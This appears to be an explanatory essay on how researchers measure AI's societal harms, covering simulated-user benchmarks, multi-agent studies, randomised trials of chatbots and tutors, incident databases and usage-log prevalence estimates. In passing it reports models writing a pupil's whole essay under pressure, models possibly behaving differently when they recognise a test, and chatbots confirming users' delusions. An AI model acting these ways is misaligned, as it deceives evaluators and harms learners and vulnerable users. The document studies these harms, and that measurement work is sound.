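A simulated pupil can't become worse at writing, because she has no skill to lose and exists for only six turns. Her conversation can show that a particular model will write the whole essay if a user presses it in a particular way, but it contains no information about how often real pupils press like that.

ImpactBench's scenarios are stress tests. Experts on the project judged that the simulated user put significant or extreme pressure on the model in 70.9 per cent of the conversations they sampled. The 16.3 per cent for learning therefore doesn't estimate how often models avoid such behaviour in ordinary use. But the pressure may matter less than it seems, because in a check on 48 scenarios, the instructions to provoke a failure raised the failure rate only from 35.9 to 39.8 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. If this holds more widely,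 a pupil who asks politely may get the finished essay almost as easily as one who insists.

The same experts found 81.4 per cent of the sampled conversations somewhat or very realistic. But these ratings are weak evidence of how often such conversations happen, because a conversation can be convincing even if few people would have one like it. Researchers could compare simulated conversations with records of real ones to see which situations appear too often in the simulation and which are missing.

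Even a perfectly representative conversation would not show how the pupil is affected. One pupil who receives a finished essay might paste it in, another might compare it with her own draft and learn something, and a third might ignore it. Finding out which happens requires evidence about people, such as randomised trials. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues acknowledge that their metrics are proxies for such outcomes, and that six turns are too few to show dependence or a gradual loss of skill.

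The models may also have recognised that they were being tested and behaved differently because of it. The researchers tested them through the interfaces that developers offer to programmers, without the instructions and safeguards of a finished product. The teacher's prompt adds such an instruction by asking for comments on a pupil's own text. This might prevent the tool from writing essays, or the tool might still write one when a pupil asks a second time. She would have to test her prompt to find out.

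### Harms that appear only when systems interact

Some harms are invisible in any test that pairs one model with one user. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) shows this unusually clearly. Researchers placed AI agents, which are language models that take actions as well as write text, in groups of nine with eight jobs to complete. Each agent's prompt contained a number. In one condition, all nine members of a group had the same number, and in the other, they had different ones. Both conditions used the same full set of prompts, and only the assignment of prompts to groups changed.

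Agents running on a model called Sol worked in groups whose members had either the same number or different numbers. They chose the option labelled A almost equally often in the two conditions, 160 and 158 times out of 216. But nine groups completed all eight jobs when the numbers differed, and none did when they were the same. Someone who tested these agents one at a time would have seen the same prompts and nearly the same choices, and could not have predicted this difference.

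Shared information can also make agents crowd together. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave populations of 50 GPT agents a tip about which road to take. When the researchers added one sentence warning that others might follow the tip, the agents crowded onto one road and left the other nearly empty. Average travel time rose from 64 to 95 minutes, although any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone. Agents from two other model families shifted in the same direction but did not all settle on one road. In mixed groups, people increasingly took the road that the agents avoided. With 15 agents and five people, the agents averaged 80 minutes and the people 44, so in a real city the delay would fall mainly on people who had let an agent choose their road.

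These are stylised games. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) used situations closer to ordinary work, with 77 scenarios in four settings where several users want different things from one limited resource. It compared a team of agents, one per user, with a single agent, the coordinator, that served everybody. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5 in three of the settings, where the agents in a team could message each other.

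| Setting | Measure of success | One agent per user | One coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers share a budget for AI use | Value of completed jobs, as a share of the best possible | 30% | 64% |
| Programmers share test machines before a release | Value of merged work, as a share of the best possible | 81% | 92% |
| Patients share a full clinic calendar | Urgent patients seen in time, with the displaced patient rebooked | 70.5% | 84.3% |

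In the fourth setting, personal assistants arranged a shared meal or trip on which one user had a particular request, and the coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the teams did. Someone had nearly always sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but in many runs that agent went ahead before the message reached it. In the research setting, by contrast, agents in larger teams tended to do nothing. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 per cent in teams of four to 10 per cent in teams of sixteen. Waiting to see what others do looks prudent in a single agent but does damage when all sixteen wait.

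Paliskara and colleagues could fix much of this. When they blocked orders until the agent had read all its messages, 73.1 per cent of Opus 5's failed runs succeeded, compared with 45.5 per cent when they only ran the same case again. In the clinic, firmer instructions raised the team's success rate to 95.3 per cent, above the coordinator's. Separate agents therefore do not necessarily do worse, but each setting needed a different fix, and a designer has to find the problem before fixing it. The researchers built conflict into every scenario, so the results do not show how often such failures happen in practice. No people took part, so the results also do not show whether patients with agents fare worse than patients who telephone the clinic themselves.

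Interactions between the components of a single product can also cause harm. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) describes a hypothetical employee who tells a workplace mental-health chatbot that he feels overwhelmed. A database adds his recent messages about deadlines and late nights. A separate service then classifies the case as a crisis, which triggers an intervention plan, and the language model writes a reply that follows the plan. The employee was only briefly stressed, but a formal report is now on file. Each component could pass its own test, since the database retrieved the right messages and the model followed the plan it received. Different companies may also control the components, and each usually sees only its own part.

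The essay tool could develop a similar cascade. A vendor might give the model each pupil's language background from the school register. The model would then tend to comment more on correct form, as it did in Tan and colleagues' study. Another program might count those comments, rate the pupil as weak at grammar, and assign her more grammar exercises. Testing the finished application could reveal that some pupils get too many exercises, but finding out why would mean tracing a case through every component. Neumann and Singh's argument is conceptual, and they do not measure how common cascades are. But they recommend only that tests of interactions complement tests of models, not replace them.

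### What model tests do well

Model tests are usually cheap, repeatable and available before release. Once the scenarios exist, researchers can run all of ImpactBench on a new model without recruiting anyone or exposing a teenager to bad advice. They can also test every model in the same situations, which real users never do. Researchers can change one detail and hold everything else constant, as Tan and colleagues did with their descriptions of pupils. This isolates the effect of one sentence in a prompt, which an observer in a classroom could not have done.

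Some tests, however, are expensive. Running a team of Opus 5 agents once through 74 of Paliskara and colleagues' scenarios uses about 3.4 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. Most researchers can't afford to repeat such tests many times, even though these tests come closest to measuring societal harm.

Bad results are generally more informative than good ones. If a model writes the whole essay when a simulated student presses it, it can do the same for a real student, and one clear failure like this can be reason enough to change the design. If the model declines in every scenario, some other wording may still get it to write the essay, so good results are a poor reason to stop looking for failures.

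The teacher can run a useful test without a benchmark. She can take twenty old essays with the names removed, run her prompt on each with and without a sentence saying that the pupil is still learning English, and compare the comments. Twenty essays would reveal only a large difference. But she can run the test before any pupil has read a comment, and repeat it whenever she edits the prompt or the vendor replaces the model.

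## Experiments with people: what trials can and cannot detect

A test can show that a model will write a pupil's essay, but not what the pupil loses as a result. Nobody can observe an essay tool's effect on a particular pupil, because she cannot spend the same year both with and without it. A randomised trial compares groups instead. Researchers choose at random who gets the tool, so the groups should be alike on average in talent, motivation and everything else, including things nobody thought to measure. The group without the tool shows roughly how the other group would have done without it, so the difference in their results estimates the tool's average effect.

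Comparisons without random assignment are much harder to interpret. In Arizona, pupils who solved at least two problems a week on Goblins, a maths website with an AI tutor, scored 0.11 standard deviations higher in a year-end test than similar pupils who used it less or not at all. (A standard deviation, or SD, is roughly the typical distance of scores from their average.) But Barshay (2026) points out in *Same researcher, opposite results* that the pupils who practised more may have been more motivated, and might have scored higher even without Goblins.

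### Chatbots and loneliness

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues asked American adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The team came from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. They randomly assigned each participant to one of nine conditions, combining three modes (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) with three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, meaning compulsive use that damages other parts of life.

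The differences between conditions were tiny. On a loneliness scale from 1 to 4, people who used the neutral voice ended 0.04 points lower than people who typed, and people who used the expressive voice ended 0.03 points lower. On an emotional dependence scale from 1 to 5, the two voice groups ended 0.07 and 0.11 points lower, respectively, than people who typed. People who had personal conversations ended 0.03 points lonelier but 0.06 points less dependent than people who had open-ended ones. For comparison, the standard deviation of loneliness at the start was 0.77 points.

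Heavy use was associated with the results that sound most like harm. For each additional standard deviation of daily use, participants ended the month 0.03 points lonelier and 0.10 points more dependent, and scored 0.05 points lower on contact with other people, which is measured from 0 to 5. But the researchers did not assign how long people talked, so this finding has the same weakness as the Goblins study. Someone having a bad month may both chat more and feel lonelier. The comparisons between voice and text have a subtler problem. Fang and colleagues adjusted them for time spent with the chatbot, but the expressive voice led people to talk longer, 6.16 minutes a day against 4.35 for text. Adjusting for something that the assignment changed can undo the balance that random assignment created between the groups.

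Dropout weakens the trial further. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, 981 (39 per cent) remained in the final sample, which left out people who skipped three days in a row, wrote very little or missed surveys. If the chatbot made some people miserable and they left, the results understate the harm. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so the slight falls in loneliness and in contact with other people over the month could be due to the holidays as easily as to ChatGPT.

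*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) describes a larger trial that comes closer to an AI-free comparison. The researchers screened 7,900 ChatGPT users and selected 2,895 who used it for at least 15 minutes a day and would accept $40 a week to stop using AI. One group gave up AI assistants for 14 days, the other for one day. A browser extension blocked the websites, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT conversations for lapses. The longer break reduced loneliness and increased social interaction. However, participants knew how long they had given up AI, so those who stopped for two weeks may have reported being more sociable because they expected to be.

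Other trials have found little effect on average. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) tested two versions of a model, one adjusted to seek a relationship with the user and the other to avoid one. After a month, the two versions differed by 0.00 SD in their effect on emotional health and 0.04 SD in their effect on social health, although the relationship-seeking version had made people feel slightly better in the moment. The 95 per cent confidence interval for emotional health ran from −0.05 to 0.05 SD, so a large average difference is unlikely. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games. Chatting had no overall effect on loneliness, and in a follow-up four weeks later the word games proved more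 habit-forming.

These results may be compatible, because taking AI away from people who have used it daily for months is a different experiment from giving people a chatbot for three or four weeks. Together they suggest that a few weeks of chatting does little to the average person, but they don't show what long-term use does. Following people for longer is hard. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), a non-randomized survey of Character.AI users, recontacted 1,182 people after about a year, and only 439 answered. Of those, 108 no longer used chatbots.

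### Why AI tutors help in one school and not in another

Three trials reported in 2026 gave students an AI tutor and got very different results. *Teaching with Gemini*, by Google and Fab AI, covers junior secondary schools in Sierra Leone. *One Click Away*, by Oreopoulos and Low, studies remedial maths sessions in Tennessee, where pupils practised on Khan Academy with its tutor, Khanmigo. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, tests a study assistant at the University of Maryland.

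| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | 12 schools, 1,763 pupils | 18 middle schools | One university, 2,379 undergraduates |
| Assigned by lot | 48 classrooms | 53 grade-level groups | 30 instructors |
| Duration | 8 weeks | 2 school years | 1 semester |
| How students used the tutor | In pairs, during lessons the teacher had planned | By clicking on it during maths practice | By choice, through the course website |
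| Comparison group | Usual maths lessons | Usual remedial maths, often with other software | Same or similar courses without the tutor |
| Actual use | 69% of pupils reached the requested 12 hours | The median pupil messaged it on a third of practice days | About 15% of students ever opened it |
| Effect | +0.26 SD on a maths test | +0.06 to +0.08 SD a year on a maths test | −0.37 SD in final grades, in sections of the same course |

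In Sierra Leone, the teacher introduced each topic, had pairs of pupils work through it with Gemini, and then led a discussion. The gain would move a pupil from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. That estimate is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.49 SD. Google was also testing its own product, although an outside firm wrote and ran the tests. Pupils who started out stronger gained more, so a school that adopted the tutor because of the average gain could widen the gap between its stronger and weaker pupils.

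Khanmigo was tested against more alternatives, because the pupils without it often practised on other maths programs. Pupils with Khanmigo gained about as much as earlier research would predict from Khan Academy without any AI. They seldom asked it for help. The median pupil messaged it in only 17 per cent of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake, and only 14.5 per cent of all messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Oreopoulos and Low conclude that the obstacle is engagement, not access. The trial supports that conclusion for this version of Khanmigo, but it can't separate the effect of the tutor from the effect of the practice, because no pupils were assigned to one without the other.

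The Maryland result is the most alarming and the hardest to believe. Bartanen (2026), an education researcher, argues in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* that a tool hardly anyone used should have had almost no effect. Some arithmetic supports him. If the whole loss of 0.37 SD had come from the 15 per cent of students who opened the assistant, they would have had to lose an average of about 2.5 SD each, enough to take a student from the middle of the class almost to the bottom. The assistant might have affected the other students indirectly, for example if instructors taught differently once it was available. But grades also depend on how strictly an instructor marks, and with only 30 instructors, chance could easily have put more of the strict markers in one group. Across all courses, the estimated loss was smaller (0.29 SD) and not significant at the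 5 per cent level.

The assistant also did little tutoring. By default it gave students answers, and only two instructors ended the semester with it set to guide students towards an answer instead. That setting can matter a great deal. Oreopoulos and Low cite an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which high school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse in exams without it. A version that only gave guidance avoided this harm. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), instructors designed the AI for their own classes, and scores on exams that students mostly sat with pen and paper rose by 0.32 SD.

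The three trials differed in whether teachers built lessons around the tutor, but also in country, age, subject, model and outcome measure, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of any one factor. It is a reasonable guess that tutors work when teachers build lessons around them. A school district could test this directly by giving every class the same tutor and randomly choosing which teachers plan lessons around it.

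### Rare harms need enormous trials

All these trials measured outcomes that everybody has, such as a test score. Even with such outcomes, small trials often miss real effects. If the teacher randomly assigned 50 pupils to the essay tool and 50 to her usual comments, she would have at least an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect only if it were about 0.56 SD or more, which is twice the gain in Sierra Leone.

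Serious harms are much harder to detect because few people suffer them. Suppose that 0.10 per cent of people have a mental health crisis in a given year, and that using a chatbot raises this to 0.12 per cent. Researchers usually want no more than a 5 per cent risk of announcing an effect that doesn't exist, and at least an 80 per cent chance of detecting one that does. The number of people needed in each group is then approximately

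n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent threshold and 0.84 from the 80 per cent chance. With 0.0010 and 0.0012, n is about 431,000.

The number is so large because the counts vary by chance. Two groups of 431,000 would have about 431 and 517 crises, a difference of 86, but two such groups would often differ by about 30 even if the chatbot had no effect. A trial the size of Fang and colleagues' would have, on average, about one crisis among all its participants, whether or not the chatbot had an effect. If people dropped out as often as they did in that trial, researchers would have to enrol about 1.1 million in each group to finish with 431,000.

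Yet the same rise among a billion users means 200,000 more people in crisis every year, so a harm can be a disaster for society even when it is far too rare for any ordinary trial to detect.

Researchers can reduce the number of participants they need by studying people at higher risk. Detecting a rise from 5 to 6 per cent, the same proportional increase, takes only about 8,200 people per group, but the result then applies only to people like them. Researchers can also measure something common that may lead to the harm, such as emotional dependence, as Fang and colleagues did, but someone still has to show that a higher score leads to more crises. A company with hundreds of millions of users could randomise a new feature among enough of them, but crises mostly happen outside the chat window, where the company has no record of them.

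### When the comparison group is affected too

A randomized trial measures the tool's effect only if one person's assignment doesn't change another person's outcome. When it does, statisticians call this interference, and it is more or less the norm for societal harm.

Suppose 200 pupils compete for 100 college places, and half of them, chosen at random, get the essay tool. If 60 of the pupils with the tool win places and 40 of the others do, the trial shows a gain of 20 percentage points. If all 200 had the tool, there would still be only 100 places. The tool did help the pupils who had it in the trial, but every place they gained was one that a pupil without it lost.

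Interference can also hide a harm. Suppose people who confide in a chatbot become two points lonelier on some scale, and their friends, who now hear from them less, become one point lonelier. If the friends are in the comparison group, the trial shows a difference of one point, which is half the true effect on users, and it misses the harm to the friends. In Ezaki and colleagues' road game, people without AI agents reached their destination sooner because the agents had crowded onto the other road. Comparing the two groups' travel times would therefore be of little use for estimating travel times in a city with no agents.

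Classrooms have many such connections. Pupils share answers, and a teacher who saves time on one group's essays may spend it on the other group's. Bingley, Dietrichson and colleagues note in *Helping the Many by Tutoring the Few* (2026) that researchers almost always evaluate tutoring by randomising students within schools, which cancels out any effect on classmates.

Some trials also measure only the people who use the system. FutureEd, an education policy group, describes a trial that gave teachers an AI teaching assistant and measured the effects on their students as well. The students felt less motivated to learn, and those whose teachers were already weaker also scored lower in final exams. Someone who had measured only the teachers' workload might well have recommended the assistant.

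### Randomising schools and regions

One remedy is to assign whole groups, or clusters, instead of individuals. If every pupil in one school has the essay tool and nobody in the next school does, the trial also measures the effects pupils have on one another. The three tutor trials instead assigned classrooms, grades or instructors within the same institution, so a pupil could still hear about the tutor from a friend in the other group.

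Clusters cost precision. Pupils in a class share a teacher and tend to resemble one another, so each additional pupil from the same class adds less information. The usual measure of this loss is the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of people in each cluster and ρ is the share of the variation in the outcome that lies between clusters. With 37 pupils in a class and a ρ of 0.15, the design effect is 6.4, so 1,763 pupils provide about as much information as 275 assigned individually. The trial in Sierra Leone seems to have lost about that much information. Its margin of error was ±0.23 SD, whereas assigning the same number of pupils individually would have given roughly ±0.09 SD.

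Rare harms require even larger trials. In schools of 1,000 pupils, a ρ of only 0.001 would double the 431,000 people per group to 862,000, or 862 schools with the tool and 862 without. The cluster also has to be large enough to contain the harm. A town might be large enough for loneliness, but college admissions and job markets cross regions, and an election covers a whole country, which may leave nothing to compare it with.

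Researchers can measure how much people affect one another by varying the share who get the tool. Some schools would give it to no pupils, some to half and some to all. Researchers can then estimate this interference by comparing pupils without the tool in the half-and-half schools with pupils in schools where nobody has it, because any difference must come from their classmates' use. This design needs more schools than one that compares only schools where every pupil has the tool with schools where none do.

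School districts are often more willing to accept a staggered release, because every school eventually gets the tool and many districts would phase it in anyway. The district randomly assigns schools to receive the tool this term, next term or the year after, and the schools still waiting serve as the comparison. That comparison ends when the last school gets the tool, so a two-year rollout won't detect harm that takes five years to build up. Analysts also have to separate the tool's effect from other changes between terms, and a school that expects the tool in spring may start preparing in autumn, while it is still in the comparison group.

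If the tool helps, waiting for clearer results also delays its benefits. The University of Maryland tested its assistant before offering it to all 40,000 students and, as Palmer (2026) reports in *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*, was still holding it back in October because the results were unclear. That delay seems a small loss because the students have other AI tools. It would be a larger loss for a school in Sierra Leone with too few qualified teachers.

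### What researchers may not do to people

Researchers may randomise people when they don't know which option is better, but a trial becomes harder to justify as the reasons to suspect harm get stronger. They can't, for example, ask a thousand lonely teenagers to spend six hours a day with a companion chatbot to see how many get worse.

The safeguards that make a trial acceptable can also make it less informative. Fang and colleagues recruited only adults, gave them mental health resources with every survey and watched for extreme use, which they didn't find. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged under 28. This was the right way to treat volunteers, but it means the trial provides very little evidence about the people who cause the most concern. In Sierra Leone, the researchers needed approval from a national ethics committee, consent from parents and teachers,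 and the pupils' own agreement. That consent doesn't cover people outside the trial.

Asking people to stop using AI avoids this problem. The deactivation trial studied people who already used AI daily, so researchers didn't have to expose anyone to anything new. But stopping doesn't simply reverse the effects of starting. For example, a friend who has drifted away may not come back within two weeks. The method also probably misses many of the most dependent users, because people who can't face two weeks without AI are unlikely to take part for $40 a week.

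### The model changes before the results arrive

Another difficulty for trials of AI products is that the products keep changing. In Sierra Leone, a Gemini update arrived on 18 November 2025, so pupils used one model for the first six weeks and its successor for the last three. The results came out the following May. Fang and colleagues' participants talked to GPT-4o, and the Maryland assistant, whose results appeared in October 2026, ran on the same model. The average effects from these last two trials are now findings about an old model.

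Google and Fab AI defend the change of model by arguing that any real classroom would use the latest version. This is fair if the question is whether a school should adopt Gemini, updates included. But because the model changed, nobody can say which model produced the gain, or whether the next one will keep it.

The design around a model can change just as quickly. In January 2026, during the second year of the Tennessee trial, Khan Academy made Khanmigo open by default, so pupils no longer had to click to open it. After the trial ended, Khan Academy introduced a broader redesign that activates the tutor throughout practice, because pupils weren't seeking its help. Oreopoulos and Low therefore measured the effects of a product that schools can no longer get. Their finding that struggling pupils often don't ask for help should hold for longer, since it concerns pupils more than software.

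## Observation after release: incidents, usage logs and population statistics

When a harm is too rare for a trial to detect, some cases still reach newspapers, courts or the company's own records. Researchers can collect these cases, study usage logs, or look for changes in population statistics. Unlike simulations, these sources cover real people using real products. However, nobody randomly assigned those people to use the products, and researchers cannot see most of what happens to them.

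### How incident databases collect and rate cases

An incident database is a public collection of reports of harm or near-harm involving AI. The best known is the AI Incident Database, which some software for prototypers also uses to illustrate possible harms. Anyone can submit a case, usually as a link to a news article, and an editor groups reports of the same event so that they count as one incident. AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) also relies mainly on press coverage and public submissions. It collects controversies as well as incidents, so it can list a disputed system before anyone has come to harm.

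Editors can also label the cases. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) describes a scheme from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) that records the type of harm and separates harm that has occurred from harm that may occur later. At the time, 214 incidents had these labels. Labelling by hand is slow, so MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses a language model instead.

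According to MIT's *Harm Taxonomy*, the model reads the database's reports on each incident and rates the harm in 13 categories. Ten of these come from the CSET scheme and include physical harm, financial loss and human rights violations. The tracker adds psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to people's knowledge and beliefs) and child sexual exploitation. Each category has five levels, from negligible, which includes incidents with no reported harm of that type, to catastrophic. One incident can count in several categories.

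MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports that the model agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other, but the experts' own agreement was weak. Two reviewers independently rated ten incidents on the ten original harm categories, and their weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that penalizes small disagreements less than large ones, was only 0.31. Several models matched or beat this when the researchers compared them with the consensus that the reviewers later reached. On a separate scale for legal risk levels, half of the eight models did worse than chance until the researchers rewrote the instructions. The researchers tested the new instructions on the same ten incidents, so the improvement may be overstated, and they plan a larger study with new cases. For now, the tracker is useful for finding incidents of a certain kind, but it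 provides poor evidence that harm has become more severe.

Better ratings wouldn't correct the bias in which cases get reported. Reporting is voluntary, the reports vary in quality, and MIT warns that some sampling bias is inevitable. A car crash in California is more likely to be recorded than a wrongly refused benefit in a country with few technology reporters. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) found that this bias heavily affected the AI Incident Database's statistics, so it instead compared similar incidents that did and did not draw a response from developers or others. Such comparisons are probably the best use of the database, since one well-documented incident is enough to show that incidents of its kind can happen.

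The tracker omits diffuse harm altogether because it rates individual incidents. MIT gives the displacement of workers as an example. *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?* (Ledford, 2025) investigated how well two popular trackers reveal AI's risks to workers, since such trackers are meant to inform policy. A company that replaces its whole support desk with a chatbot may make the news, but a graduate whom nobody hires because teams now need fewer juniors probably won't know that AI was involved. Nobody will file a report when a pupil gets one note too many about apostrophes, either.

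### Counts need a denominator

Under one of its classifications, the AI Incident Database lists 560 incidents as unintentional and 416 as intentional. These numbers don't show that accidents are more common than misuse, because journalists may find accidents easier to discover. They also don't show how risky AI is, because they aren't divided by a measure of use, such as the number of users, conversations or hours. If reported chatbot incidents double in a year while the number of conversations triples, reported incidents per conversation fall by a third.

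Research on road safety shows how much work it takes to turn reports into a rate. American crash databases do not record pregnancy, but police officers sometimes mention it in their written accounts of a crash. In *Counting the Uncounted*, Rafe and Das (2026) searched all 5,018,079 accounts from Texas between 2017 and 2025, used a model to check the likely cases, and corrected for its errors. They estimated that 5,467 crashes had a documented pregnancy. Because the crash records also list the people involved, Rafe and Das could calculate a rate, which ranged from 1.13 to 1.45 per 1,000 female drivers aged 15 to 49.

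They then used birth statistics to estimate how many pregnant drivers should have appeared in the accounts. The police never recorded more than 3.09 per cent of them in any year. Officers were also far more likely to mention a pregnancy when the driver was hurt, although a crash can harm a fetus without seriously injuring the mother. A fall in the count could therefore mean fewer crashes or fewer mentions by officers. AI incident databases very likely have similar gaps, but they have no equivalent of birth statistics, so nobody can say even roughly what share of cases they contain.

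### Estimates from usage logs

A company that runs a chatbot can count both problem cases and total use. It has a classifier label a sample of conversations, then divides the number that show signs of trouble by the sample size. Pinterest does something similar every day with images and videos that break its rules. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) explain that user reports are not enough, partly because people who look for forbidden content don't report it. Their estimates correlate only weakly with confirmed user reports. They measure the share of views instead of the share of posts, since one post may reach millions of people and another nobody.

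In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave estimates for three kinds of distress:

| Signs in the conversation | Share of users in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent (for messages, also suicidal thoughts) | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

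From OpenAI's figures, Platformer calculated that about 560,000 of more than 800 million weekly users showed signs of psychosis or mania, and 1.2 million showed signs of suicidal planning. Some people show more than one sign, so these counts can't be added to get a total. OpenAI called its figures an initial analysis that might change significantly.

The company's later publications have been less informative on this point. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), published in February, reported more than 900 million weekly users but gave no new rates of distress. In October 2026 the company issued its first report on teenagers. According to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), fewer than 2 per cent use it for more than three hours at a stretch. These figures measure only time spent, and even a ten-minute conversation can be harmful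 to a teenager.

Outsiders can make estimates only from conversations that people have made public. In *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 620,699 public ChatGPT conversations. They found that 0.21 per cent involved a real person explicitly seeking help for a psychological problem, while 4.90 per cent touched on mental health in any way. The broader definition gave a rate 23 times higher, so two companies that publish different rates may have counted different things.

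### Distress is not the same as harm

OpenAI's figures describe people who showed signs of distress while using ChatGPT. People become distressed with or without chatbots, and some open ChatGPT because they are distressed. The rate for a given week could be the same whether the chatbot calmed all of them or made all of them worse. Even a rise from one year to the next could mean that more people who were already ill had started using it, or that people had become more willing to confide in it.

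*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, comes closer to measuring harm. The researchers used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025, recording the user's state separately from what the chatbot did. About one conversation in 300 showed a severely vulnerable user. In 0.076 per cent of conversations, the chatbot created a severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality, for instance by confirming a delusion. Signs that a distortion had actually happened, such as a user acting on a false belief, appeared in 0.048 per cent. In about 0.018 per cent (the categories may overlap), users had taken actions that did not fit their own values, such as sending a message that Claude had drafted and then regretting it.

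Sharma and colleagues regard these last two figures as a likely lower bound, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never return to say so. That is true, but the classifier can also raise false alarms. When they compared it with human raters, more than 95 per cent of its ratings fell within one severity level of the human rating. This check does not show how often the classifier rated a moderate case as severe, and because severe cases are so rare, a few such mistakes could account for much of the total. The published confidence interval for distorted views of reality, 0.045 to 0.052 per cent, looks precise only because it leaves out classification errors.

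Chat logs can show whether the user or the chatbot drives a delusional conversation, which confirming a case does not establish. Tech Policy Press reports that the researcher Jared Moore turned from simulations to real chat logs to see how these problems arise with actual people. If the chatbot is the first to suggest that the neighbours are spying, it is more to blame than if the user arrives convinced of it. In Sharma and colleagues' data, users most often sought out the distortion themselves and built on it. But the order of messages can't show whether the same person would have found encouragement elsewhere, such as on a web forum. Answering that requires comparing users with similar people who don't use the chatbot and recording what happens to both groups later.

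### Why rare events are so easy to overcount

Two numbers describe a classifier's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that it flags, and specificity is the share of other conversations that it correctly leaves alone. Suppose that 0.1 per cent of conversations show signs of a crisis, and that a classifier has a sensitivity of 90 per cent and a specificity of 99 per cent. Out of a million conversations:

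| | Conversations | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Real signs of a crisis | 1,000 | 900 |
| No signs of a crisis | 999,000 | 9,990 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,890 |

Only 900 of the 10,890 flagged conversations, about 8 per cent, are real cases. A company that published the flagged share would report a rate of 1.09 per cent, about eleven times too high. The classifier rarely flags an ordinary conversation by mistake, but there are so many ordinary conversations that the false flags outnumber the real cases. OpenAI makes the same point in a footnote to its figures, comparing its system to a test for a rare disease.

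If the two error rates are known, a formula can correct the result. The raw rate is made up of the real cases that the classifier catches and the false alarms:

raw rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (raw rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives this formula, which goes back to Rogan and Gladen (1978). In the example, it gives (0.01089 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.00089 / 0.89 = 0.001, or 0.1 per cent, which is the true rate.

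But the correction works only if the company's figure for specificity is almost exactly right. Suppose the company believes the specificity is 99 per cent when it is really 99.2 per cent. The classifier then raises 7,992 false alarms instead of 9,990, and the raw rate is 0.889 per cent. Using 99 per cent in the formula gives (0.00889 − 0.01) / 0.89, or about −0.12 per cent, which is impossible for a share of conversations. If the specificity is really 98.8 per cent, the same formula gives 0.32 per cent, more than three times the true rate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the classifier is weak, because the denominator is then close to zero. Here the classifier is good and the denominator is 0.89, but the correction is still unstable because the numerator is a tiny difference between two much larger numbers.

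This can happen with real data. McBain and colleagues report a sensitivity of 87 per cent and a specificity of 95 per cent, from 370 conversations that people had also labelled, but they do not correct their prevalence estimates. Correcting with those values changes even their higher rate from 4.90 per cent to −0.12 per cent. Rounding could explain the negative result, since a specificity of 95.4 per cent would give a small positive rate. Their accuracy figures also imply that the classifier flagged about 14 per cent of the 370 conversations, nearly three times the higher rate for the full collection. Perhaps the accuracy check used a looser criterion than either definition, in which case it is weak evidence of how accurate either published rate is.

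Measuring specificity to within 0.1 percentage points would take about 38,000 hand-labelled conversations without signs of a crisis, and an error of 0.1 points would still shift the estimate by more than the entire true rate. Having people check some of the flagged conversations takes much less work. If they read 1,000 of the 10,890 and confirm 83, the company can estimate that about 900 of all the flagged conversations are real cases, give or take 190. This check does not cover the cases the classifier missed, which are hard to find among nearly a million unflagged conversations. To look for such cases, Rafe and Das ran their model on 499,306 of the accounts that their first search had not picked out.

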